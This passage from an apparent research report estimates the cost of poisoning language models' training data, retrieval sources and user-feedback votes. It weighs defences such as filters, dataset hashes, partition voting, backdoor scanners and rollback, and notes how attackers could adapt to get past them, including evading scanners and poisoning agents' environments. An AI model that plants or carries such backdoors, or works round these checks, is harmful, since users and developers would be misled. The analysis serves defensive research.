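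A cap on votes per account can even make an attack cheaper, because it discards honest votes too. If 2,000 honest users have each voted five times against a false answer, an attacker who casts ten votes per account needs more than 10,000 votes to outvote them. At about 13.5 cents each, those votes cost $1,354. If only one vote per account counts, the attacker has just 2,000 honest votes to beat. That takes more accounts but far fewer conversations, and costs about $793.

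More generally, let *k* be the number of votes an honest user casts on the subject, *m* the number an attacker can cast per account without a cap, *A* the price of an account and σ the cost of the conversations behind one usable vote. For each honest user, the attacker pays *k*(σ + *A*/*m*) without the cap and σ + *A* with it. The cap therefore raises the attacker's cost only if

$$A\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right) > (k-1)\,\sigma .$$

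In the example, σ is 10.6 cents, so each account would have to cost more than 85 cents. The cap works better on subjects that honest users rarely vote on, because it discards few honest votes there.

Developers could limit each website's influence in the same way, by counting only one page per domain. The base-case attacker would then need 2,500 domains for its 2,500 pages. At an assumed $1 per domain, that would raise the break-even value from $2,500 to $3,333 a month. But an honest site with 10,000 useful pages would lose nearly all of its influence, which is a large loss for a defence that makes the attack a third more expensive.

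Carlini and colleagues suggest a related rule: trusting a pairing of image and caption only if it appears on many websites. Applied to text, this rule would multiply the placements an attacker needs. If a claim had to appear on five sites, the base-case break-even value would rise to $5,833. The rule would also exclude anything that only one honest site reports, such as local news or the results of a new experiment.

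### Giving reliable users more weight

Instead of counting all accounts equally, a developer can give more weight to users whose past votes were good. It would need some answers whose quality it had already checked. Suppose that voters choose between two answers, make mistakes independently and have no other information. If a user is right with probability *q*, the weight that makes the overall result most accurate is proportional to

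$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A user who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, and one who is right 99% of the time gets 4.6.

Votes from new accounts would then be ignored until the accounts had built up a record, so an attacker would have to pay for some honest votes from each one. Assuming 20 honest votes at 5 cents each were enough, every account would cost an extra $1. The break-even value would rise from $1,931 to $2,598 with one planted vote per account, but only from $1,757 to $1,824 with ten, because the extra $1 would be spread over more planted votes.

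A careful attacker could also gain more influence than an honest user. Someone who votes correctly on everything except the target subject could get 99% of the checked answers right, and each of their votes would then count about twice as much as one from an honest user who is right 90% of the time. The formula's assumption that mistakes are independent also fails, because one person controls all the planted votes. A developer would therefore have to look for groups of accounts that vote alike, as well as scoring each account.

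Among honest users, newcomers lose the most influence. Experts can lose influence too, if they disagree with the developer about an answer that the developer has checked and misjudged.

### Fingerprints for datasets

Controls on web data often check the source of the content rather than the person behind it. The main one is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If the publisher of an image dataset supplies a hash for every image, downloaders can reject any image that has changed since the publisher collected it. If they do, an attacker who buys expired domains and serves new images from them has an admission rate of zero, however many domains they buy.

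Carlini and colleagues recommended hashes to the maintainers of the ten datasets in their 2023 study, and six adopted them. Two of the others, both collections of faces, already had hashes, but these had not helped much because most of the popular programs for downloading the collections never checked them. The researchers therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. The three newer datasets they examined for the revised paper had no hashes.

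Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A downloader who insisted on a match would lose 62% of the available images. By comparison, expired domains hosted about 1% of the dataset, and an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough of them to control roughly 0.08%.

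A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can alter an image to match it. Carlini and colleagues conclude that such fingerprints would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

Hashes are even less useful to a system that has to learn from new pages. A hash can show that a page hasn't changed since someone first recorded it, but not that the page was accurate at that time. A page published yesterday has no earlier version to compare it with, and a changed page may contain newer facts, which are what the developer wants. General web crawls have no trusted original copy, so an attacker who publishes a false page before the crawler arrives will get a valid hash for it.

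### Random order and waiting periods

The timed attack on Wikipedia worked because an attacker could predict when the copying program would reach an article. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order instead. Carlini and colleagues calculate that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a malicious edit. If the copying is spread randomly over 24 hours, an edit made at a random moment has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being in place when its article is copied.

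This is more than the 6.5% that the same researchers estimated for the timed attack, but it doesn't show that random order helps the attacker, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate for an attacker with imprecise predictions, and the average of 2.5 hours includes a few edits that lasted a very long time. An attacker with perfect timing could get nearly every edit into the snapshot, so random order protects mainly against attackers who can predict well. It hardly inconveniences honest users, but attackers could get around it by using several accounts to restore their edits.

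A waiting period would be more effective. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. About half of the malicious edits that volunteers undo last more than five minutes, but only a tenth last more than a day. If an attacker can time an edit to within five minutes of the copy, the delay would cut the share of malicious edits that end up in the copy by a factor of five. The attacker in the study had to allow for timing errors of about an hour, and a third of the edits lasted that long, so the cut would be roughly threefold. Poisoning 250 articles would then take about 12,000 edits instead of 3,850.

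If the system waited a day before using new edits, honest users would lose only a day's worth of updates. But the delay helps only if somebody reviews the content. Attackers could respond by choosing neglected articles or languages with few volunteers, or by making changes that look correct to a human editor. Nobody corrects a false page on the attacker's own website, so even waiting a month before using it would only postpone the attacker's income.

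Waiting could work better for votes, because it gives the developer time to find fake accounts and discard their votes. Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the accounts in the researchers' first purchase. If a chatbot developer waited a month before training and caught the same share of fake accounts, the admission rate for planted votes would fall from the assumed 10% to 3.2%. The attacker would need 6,250 votes instead of 2,000, and the break-even value would rise from $1,757 to $1,949.

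A month-long delay would make Cursor's training method for Tab unusable, because the method needs users' reactions to the current version. Developers who retrain their systems quickly therefore have the least time to check who their contributors are.

### Rules and penalties

Rules against manipulation raise the expected penalty *L*. On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change applies existing rules to AI answers and adds no new ones. Google may take action against sites that break these rules. For a company that gets most of its customers through Google, losing its place in the search results could cost far more than a GEO campaign brings in. But the policy covers only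 Google Search, so it does less to deter companies from manipulating another firm's chatbot.

Southern reports that a Cornell Tech paper shows why enforcing the policy at the source is difficult. One likely reason, according to other research, is that the source is often a website full of honest content. *GEOHunter* (2026) explains that traditional search spammers usually had to run or break into websites and build links to them. A GEO seller only needs an article to be among the pages a chatbot retrieves, and can publish it on a platform that the chatbot's search tool already trusts. Such platforms supply a good part of what chatbots cite. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a study in which about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions led to user-written content.

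Google can hardly remove a large forum from its results because of a few planted posts. If it ignores only those posts, the seller loses about a dollar for each. It could also filter out promotional writing in general, but a lenient filter favours whoever can produce the most text, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) warns that a strict one may penalize small publishers who honestly describe their own products.

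Enforcement also has to be fast. The 2015 survey describes how luxury brands went to court to seize tens of thousands of web domains that sold counterfeits. A seizure typically took two months, and the sellers kept spare domains ready, so their business continued almost unharmed. A GEO post can appear in a chatbot's answers within an hour. If removing it took two months, the buyer of a three-month subscription would still get most of what they paid for.

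Governments can impose heavier penalties. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, published by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, lists existing Chinese laws against false advertising, unfair competition and consumer deception that could apply to planted articles. Proposals in early 2026 included credibility ratings for GEO companies and a specific ban on AI data poisoning. A crackdown would have some precedent. About ten years ago, the annual television programme that later exposed the GEO trade criticized online advertising, and several years of enforcement and a major revision of the advertising law followed.

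The effect of a fine depends on the chance of having to pay it. Without any penalty, the cheapest GEO subscription breaks even at an estimated $347 a month. A 1% chance of a $20,000 fine would raise the break-even value to $480, and a 10% chance would raise it to $1,680. The fine and both probabilities are assumptions. Such a fine might deter the company whose product the articles praise, because investigators can see who benefits. It would do less to deter an anonymous seller, and least to deter someone who poisons a model's weights, because that leaves little visible evidence.

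### Looking for a choke point

Defenders would gain most by targeting a resource that attackers need, that few suppliers offer and that takes a long time to replace. Spammers' banks were such a resource, and cutting them off has since worked in practice. According to the 2015 survey, brand owners complained to the card networks in 2011 and 2012 and disrupted the spammers' payments for months at a time. One test purchase was enough to identify a bank, and the bank could seize more than $1 million from a single merchant. The spammers then began screening out test purchases and dropping the products of companies that complained.

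A company that poisons a chatbot to sell its own legal product doesn't depend on such a bank, but the specialists it hires may have a similar weakness. *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace* (2015) studied SEOClerks, a site where people sold fake clicks, plays and followers. The site held buyers' money until the seller had delivered, so all payments went through its own accounts at PayPal and two other payment companies. A few users brought in most of the revenue. The paper proposes acting against both the accounts and these users, but it didn't test whether the trade would move elsewhere. Such a move can take months. In 2008, internet companies cut off McColo, a hosting firm that served several large botnets. Spam fell by more than 35%, and the spammers needed five months to shift to other providers.

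Restricting phone companies is a less effective way to limit fake accounts. Ten companies supplied the phone numbers for half of the abusive Google accounts, but more than 1,000 others supplied the rest, and nearly all of the ten had mostly honest customers.

The best places to make retrieval manipulation more expensive are the websites that chatbots cite most. Stricter checks on authors there could greatly raise the cost of targeting a chatbot like Baidu's Wenxin, which relies heavily on a few sites. DeepSeek draws on a wider range of sites, so sellers who targeted it would have many more alternatives. The sites may also have little incentive to add checks, since some of them charge to publish articles and would be turning away paying customers to protect another company's chatbot.

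Web training data has no comparable bottleneck among outside suppliers. An attacker can use expired domains, comments, code or ordinary articles, and switch between them for a few dollars. But all of this material must pass through the developer's own collection and filtering, where it can be rejected without anyone else's cooperation.

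## Defences that remove poisoned data or limit its effect

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a developer's defences against poisoned data by whether they work before, during or after training. Filtering happens before training, and it is the only one of these defences that every large developer is known to use.

### What filters look for

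A deduplication filter looks for runs of words that pages share and keeps one copy of any repeated text. It defeats an attacker who posts the same article on 250 websites. But the attacker can use a language model to rewrite the article for each site, for a fraction of a cent per version.

Quality filters estimate whether a page resembles good training text, and they can rate fluent poisoned text highly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* applied the classifier behind DCLM-baseline, an open training set, to material from the Poison Fountain project. The classifier rated 42.6% of this material worth keeping, compared with only 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw crawl. The study also compared poisoned examples from three published attacks with clean counterparts. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned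 version survived more often.

A meaningless trigger word makes a sentence harder to predict, so a filter that measures perplexity may catch it. Poison without odd words easily gets past such a filter. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) hid poison in the kind of training data that developers use to improve benchmark scores. A perplexity filter allowed to discard 5% of the clean examples caught 2.8% of one poisoned set and none of another, which is worse than discarding examples at random, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. In a related test on the model's answers, practically every poisoned example was easier to predict than every clean one. A filter that removed unusually predictable examples would have caught these, but an attacker who knew about it could make the next batch slightly harder to predict.

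Outlier tests discard examples that lie far from the rest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) analysed a filter that discards examples far from the centre of their class. They gave the filter the true centres, which no real developer knows, and searched for the most damaging attack. On two image datasets, the classifier's error never exceeded 4%, even when the attacker added 30% poison. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many features irrelevant to the verdict, which lets an attacker do harm while staying near the centre.

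A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could move the estimated centres and raise the error on one of the image sets to 40%. With 5% or less, the filter still worked on both sets. An outsider will rarely supply 30% of a whole dataset, but could easily supply 30% of its data on an obscure product.

Newer filters have a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three outlier detectors and an AI judge on fine-tuning data that was about 2% poisoned, and most configurations found no poison. Captioned images seem easier to check, because a filter can use both the picture and the text. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents such a filter, which caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets but discarded up to 16.2% of the clean examples. Three older filters caught between 7% and 47% of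 the poison on average, and the best of them discarded 23% of the clean data.

### What a filter adds to the attacker's bill

If a new filter catches a share *r* of the poison that would otherwise get through, the admission rate falls from *a* to *a*(1 − *r*). The attacker then has to place

$$\frac{n}{a(1-r)}$$

examples. The table keeps the other base-case assumptions, including the dose of 250, and shows the break-even value for two assumed placement costs.

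| Poison the new filter catches | Admission rate | Placements needed | Break-even value per month at $1 each | Break-even value per month at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2,500 | $2,500 | $1,675 |
| 50% | 5% | 5,000 | $3,333 | $1,683 |
| 90% | 1% | 25,000 | $10,000 | $1,750 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 250,000 | $85,000 | $2,500 |

A filter that catches half of the poison gives little protection. One that catches 90% cuts the admission rate from 10% to 1%, so the attacker needs 25,000 placements instead of 2,500. This quadruples the break-even value if each placement costs $1, but raises it by less than 5% if each costs one cent.

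These figures are for an attacker who doesn't respond to the filter. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test drafts against it and place only those that pass, so the filter adds to the attacker's fixed cost but barely raises the cost of placement. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, because a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates. Commercial developers keep their filters secret, which at least forces an outsider to guess how they work.

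False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that, for pages that chatbots retrieve, false alarms outnumber real detections when attacks are rare, unless the false-positive rate is extremely low. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. That is too many to read, so the developer has to discard them unread.

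This may be acceptable for web text, since developers already discard most of what they crawl. It is harder to accept for a fine-tuning set of 10,000 carefully chosen examples, or for a subject covered by only a few unpoisoned pages.

### Voting among separately trained models

A filter that works on known attacks may fail on new ones. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence whose guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. The developer splits the training data into *k* groups, using a fixed formula that assigns each example based only on its content, so adding one example can't move any of the others. The developer then trains a separate model on each group. All *k* models classify each input, and the most common answer is the output.

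An added example ends up in only one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose that 250 models cast 170 votes for the correct answer, 60 for the runner-up and 20 for other answers. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a vote for the correct answer into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 110 by two. The correct answer is therefore certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor \frac{170-60}{2} \right\rfloor = 55$$

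poisoned examples if it wins ties, and 54 if it doesn't.

This number is a minimum, which the attacker reaches only if one poisoned example can take over a whole model and each example lands in a different group. At the base-case placement cost and admission rate, getting 55 examples into training costs $550, less than the $2,500 the attacker pays for placement when there is no voting. The real price would probably be much higher. If each model took 250 poisoned examples to corrupt (an assumption), the attacker would need to get about 13,750 into training, and the break-even value would rise to $47,500 a month.

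Votes are also seldom as lopsided as 170 to 60. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs:

| Number of models | Images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated on at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

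More models mean more votes for the attacker to change, but each model learns from fewer images and makes more mistakes, so the votes become closer. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images even without an attack. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn, 1,200 models reached 95.85% accuracy and tolerated 448 poisoned examples on at least half of the test images.

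The guarantee improves greatly if the attacker can falsify only labels. Every model can then train on all the images without their labels, and the developer splits only the labels into groups. On CIFAR-10, 250 models voting together were right 90.33% of the time and tolerated 124 false labels, one short of the maximum possible with 250 votes. This applies to a dishonest annotator but not to a chatbot user who votes on answers, because that user also writes the prompts.

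There may be little room to improve on partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate predictions require *m* clean examples, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*m* poisoned ones. If that is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as little data as possible.

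### Why voting is too costly for large language models

Training many models need not take longer than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) replaced one image classifier with 16 narrower ones, each trained on a sixteenth of the data. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. But all 16 had to run for every prediction, so the time to classify 50,000 images rose from about 15 seconds to 119. When the computer processed more images at once, it rose from 14 seconds to 78.

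A chatbot using this defence would have to run 250 models for every token it writes, and its answers would be worse because none of those models could do what a large one does. Splitting 15 trillion training tokens among 250 models would leave 60 billion for each. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 3 billion parameters.

Text also complicates the guarantee because changing one token affects all the tokens after it, and a harmless change of wording would count as a successful attack. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between two guarantees: that an answer stays the same, and that poison can't produce a particular harmful output. The second can be considerably stronger. In the example of 250 models, an attacker would need about 85 poisoned examples instead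 of 55 to produce an answer that no model currently gives, because that answer starts with no votes.

Ghitu and Wicker applied voting to post-training, including for agents that call tools. Voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but answers remained slow. Training only part of each model separately speeds up answers but weakens the guarantee. If all the models start from the same pre-trained weights, a backdoor in those weights can influence every vote.

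### Guarantees based on time

A defence that tolerates only a limited number of poisoned examples gives little protection when an attacker can add thousands more for a few dollars. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead measures attacks by when they began and how long they lasted. An attacker can post any number of pages today but can't change when a crawler first collected them.

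One defence trains a separate model on each month's data and decides each output by a vote among the latest 24 models. An attack that began eight months ago can have affected at most eight of them, however much poison it involved. If all 24 would have agreed without the attack, the 16 older models still outvote the rest.

Wang and Feizi tested this on about 190,000 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. For a sizable share of the headlines, no attack could change the assigned category if it had begun within the last 8 to 11 months or had lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The limit on duration is lower because it must hold even for attacks timed to do the most harm.

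If the developer dates each page by when the crawler first saw it, a planted page affects only one monthly model, even if it appears in later crawls. If the 24 models would otherwise all agree, the base-case attacker would have to poison 13 of them. At $2,500 each, placement would cost $32,500, and the attacker would wait about a year for any income. The break-even value would be $12,500 a month. A government could spend that much and wait that long.

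A developer who retrains every month needs little extra training, because they can reuse the earlier models. But old models lack recent facts. In the headline data, a model trained on the latest month sorted 59% of world news correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. In a vote among 24 monthly models, only two would have training data covering an event from two months ago. The experiment also reduced the compute needed to run the models by sharing one pre-trained language model and training only a small final layer each month, so the guarantee would not cover poison in the shared part.

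### Checking a small sample

A developer can pay people to examine a random sample of the data. If *n* poisoned examples have reached the dataset and the developer checks a share φ of it, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-\varphi)^n.$$

If an attacker plants 250 poisoned examples, a random check of 1% of the data has a 92% chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 0.1% has a 22% chance. Finding one may be enough to uncover the rest, since the developer can then search for similar examples or for others from the same source. The risk to the attacker grows with the size of the campaign, and one who needs 600,000 planted votes is practically certain to have some of them checked.

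Even 1% of a large dataset is a lot to check. For 10 million documents, that is 100,000 documents, which would cost $50,000 to review at an assumed 50 cents each. Reviewers can also easily spot gibberish, but they may not recognize a planted opinion about a running shoe, because it looks like any other.

Verified data can also protect a learner without anyone finding the poison. Suppose that a developer wants to know which of two answers people prefer, and pays trusted raters to score both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true averages differ by Δ and the developer collects *m* verified ratings of each answer, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of picking the wrong one to

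$$\delta \le e^{-m\Delta^2/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

ratings of each are enough for any chosen δ. With a difference of 0.1 and a 1% risk of error, the developer needs about 1,840 verified ratings in total. The number of planted votes doesn't appear in the formula, because the decision ignores unverified votes.

When there are many ratings, the developer needs to verify only a small share of them. To keep the risk of error no higher than one divided by the total number of ratings, it would need to verify about 5,500 of a million ratings (0.55%), or about 6,400 of 10 million (0.06%).

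This settles only one comparison, however, and a chatbot answers questions on millions of subjects. A developer could verify ratings on medicines and elections but not on every brand of blood pressure monitor, so an attacker can choose a subject that nobody checks. Close comparisons are also expensive to verify, and a few planted votes can change their result. If the difference between the answers is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the developer needs 100 times as many verified ratings.

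### Tests before release

Tests before release lower the success probability *s*. If they stop a share *q* of poisoned models, *s* falls to *s*(1 − *q*), so a test that stopped half of them would double the break-even value.

Ordinary benchmarks probably stop far fewer than half of poisoning attacks, as the experiments on user feedback suggested. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and compared them with clean models trained in the same way. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four benchmarks was within about 2.5% of the clean models' average.

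Some poisoned models' scores did shift, by up to 10%, on one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests lowered the score, while those that made it speak badly of something raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that any unusual change could be a sign of tampering. But a developer who has just added a month of new data has no clean, otherwise identical model for comparison, and updates without poison change scores too. Poison also made up 10% of the training data for most of these models, far more than an outsider could normally supply, so a real attack might change scores less.

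### Scanning for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. It then tests strings that recur in the results as possible triggers. A real trigger makes the model largely ignore the connection between the trigger and the rest of the prompt, and makes the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer.

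The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If the scanner detected the base-case attack at the same rate as it did the poisoned models, the attack's probability of success would fall from 50% to about 6%, and the break-even value would rise to $20,500 a month.

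The scanner would probably do worse against an outsider's poisoned web pages than in the experiments, where the backdoors were planted through fine-tuning. Web pages enter during pre-training, when the model trains on far more other text and may not memorize them as well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and that open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, is harder to detect. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API can't run it.

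Backdoors that respond to a topic may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model with such a backdoor, and only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method looks for prompts close to the trigger. For a backdoor that responded to a deployment marker, it found phrases such as "you are now deployed", which pointed to the trigger but did not activate the backdoor.

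The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A normal model answers in Spanish when told to, which technically resembles a backdoor, so a scanner that looks for any conditional behaviour will raise many false alarms. Microsoft's results show that this argument is too pessimistic about simple backdoors, but it still seems right about subtle ones.

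A defender who knows the attacker's aim may still fail to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues gave the defender that knowledge and tried about 24,000 candidate strings on each model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, so the test measured only whether the defender could recognise it. Methods that searched for triggers from scratch never found one, and instead found jailbreaks, strings that make even a clean model misbehave. A further test based on the model's weights removed most of these false leads.

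In the version of the attack closest to what a business would want, the model was meant to produce negative statements about a named person whenever that person was mentioned. It worked in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This version had no added trigger for a token search to find.

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can sometimes evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of the 16 made by an attacker who had adapted to it. That attacker chose which parts of the model to train, which an outsider who only plants data can't do, so the failure matters more for poisoned open-weight models.

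### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

When a developer discovers a planted behaviour in a released model, the fastest remedy is to roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint, which shortens the attack's lifetime *T*. If discovery and rollback together take a week (about a quarter of a month) instead of six months, the base-case break-even value rises from $2,500 to $60,000 a month. Restoring the checkpoint takes little time, so nearly all of the delay is in noticing the problem. An attack that users never report and tests never detect can keep its full lifetime.

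The developer also has to choose a checkpoint from before the poisoning. If the developer can test for the poisoned behaviour, and it has persisted since it first appeared, they can test the middle checkpoint, discard half of the possibilities and repeat. Seven tests are enough for 128 checkpoints. This doesn't work for a backdoor that responds only to an unknown trigger.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model is safer but discards more training on clean data. To recover the lost improvements, a developer who rolls back six weeks has to repeat six weeks of training without the poisoned data. If that data stays in the training set, or the crawler collects it again, the next update can reintroduce the behaviour.

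Replacing the weights is not enough to clean up an agent that stores notes or uses add-on tools. Matsuoka points out that a malicious add-on stays in place when the model is replaced, and that restoring a contaminated backup can bring back a dormant instruction. An attacker might also try to provoke rollbacks by planting something conspicuous, so that the developer discards good updates along with the bad one.

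Rollback works better when other defences slow the attack down. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi suggest that forcing every attack to take months gives developers time to find the poison, and that attacks would be worth little if developers could reverse them soon after they succeed.

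## How AI agents change costs for attackers and defenders

An attacker with a capable AI agent doesn't have to pay people to write planted pages, talk to a chatbot or question each new version of a model. A developer can use the same kind of agent to read training data and test models. The attacker still has to buy some things that software can't produce, such as phone numbers.

### Writing the documents

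The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments came to about 420,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an AI model can write them for $4.20. At the base-case admission rate of 10%, the attacker needs ten times as many documents, which cost $42 to write. That is less than 2% of the $2,500 it costs to place them.

The price of text is also falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 2,500 documents would cost $3.23 after one year and 25 cents after two. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate probably fits better here, because models have been able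 to write plausible articles for several years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the 13-fold figure on tests of mathematics, science and games, which are not much like writing a product review.

Which estimate is right hardly matters to a poisoner, because even free text would lower the base-case break-even value by at most $14 a month. The larger saving came earlier, when models replaced human writers. At an assumed $10 per article, human writers would charge $25,000 for 2,500 differently worded articles, and the break-even value would be more than $10,800 a month.

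### Preparation and testing

Agents could save the attacker more on the $5,000 fixed cost. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares poisoned fine-tuning data and trains a model on it with little human help. In one test, the agent taught models to recommend a particular brand when a user mentioned its product category. When 200 of 1,000 training examples were poisoned, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the planted behaviour 94–96% of the time. With ten poisoned examples, the rate was 31–61%.

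This test doesn't support the conclusion by Li's team that agent-made backdoors are more effective than hand-made ones. Four older methods succeeded 89–100% of the time with 200 examples. The agent's examples scored better for stealth, at 5.0 compared with 2.0 to 3.7, so the agent mainly saved labour and made the poison harder to notice. The agent put its examples straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what placing them would cost an outsider.

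Agents can learn about a target by trial and error too. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that hid malicious code in software projects and got coding agents to trigger it in over 60% of cases on average, after about five to eight trials per project. That attack changes what an agent reads without changing its weights. But some developers train new agents on records of earlier agents' work, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) warns that an attacker can plant a lasting backdoor in the new agents by poisoning the environment where the earlier ones work, without any access to the training pipeline.

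Testing a released model is cheap. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a brand's share of a chatbot's recommendations has risen from 10% to 15%. Comparing about 700 answers from the old version with 700 from the new one gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At an assumed 500 tokens per answer, this costs $7, and an agent could run the test on the day of every release. But the agent can't speed up the release or tell the attacker why a poisoning attempt failed.

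AI agents may do little to make up for criminals' lack of skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied AI use on underground forums, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages, and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts, while people who already had skills used AI for routine programming. Poisoners probably have fewer ready-made scripts to choose from, so agents might help them more. The study also covers early adoption, and agents have improved since.

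### Accounts, domains and reputations

A 500-token conversation costs half a cent at the assumed price, a tenth of the 5 cents assumed earlier for a chatbot session. With ten votes per account, the cost of a usable vote falls from about 14 cents to 4. The account now makes up almost three-quarters of that cost, up from about a fifth. If the price of text fell another 13-fold, a vote would still cost 3 cents because the attacker also has to pay for phone verification.

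Agents can run these accounts once they exist. The forum study found that AI had the biggest effects in trades that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. It also describes the routine work of administration, customer management and getting the money out as a main barrier to growth. Agents can do some of the administration and customer management, but a criminal still needs a bank or payment service that will release the money.

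Old domains stay scarce. An agent can register a new domain in seconds, but it can't make the domain ten years old, and it pays the same price as anyone else for an expired one.

Trusted reputations are also scarce, but AI can help an attacker exploit someone else's. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, says such an operation would have struggled to write this convincingly a few years ago.

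Publishing through outlets with existing reputations was slow, however. The articles came out over about 15 months, or six to seven a month. At that pace, getting 250 articles into training data would take about three years, even if every one were included. Outlets can also react, as Middle East Monitor did when it took down the author pages after publishing at least 21 of the articles.

### The base case with agents

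Suppose that agents cut the fixed cost from $5,000 to $500 and the placement cost from $1 to 10 cents. The attacker pays $750 in total, and the break-even value falls from $2,500 to $250 a month. If the need for accounts keeps the placement cost at $1, the break-even value falls only to $1,000 a month. The last column adds a new filter that catches 90% of the poison that would otherwise get through. All the costs are assumptions.

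| Fixed cost | Placement cost | Break-even value per month | With the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.00 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| $5,000 | $0.10 | $1,750 | $2,500 |
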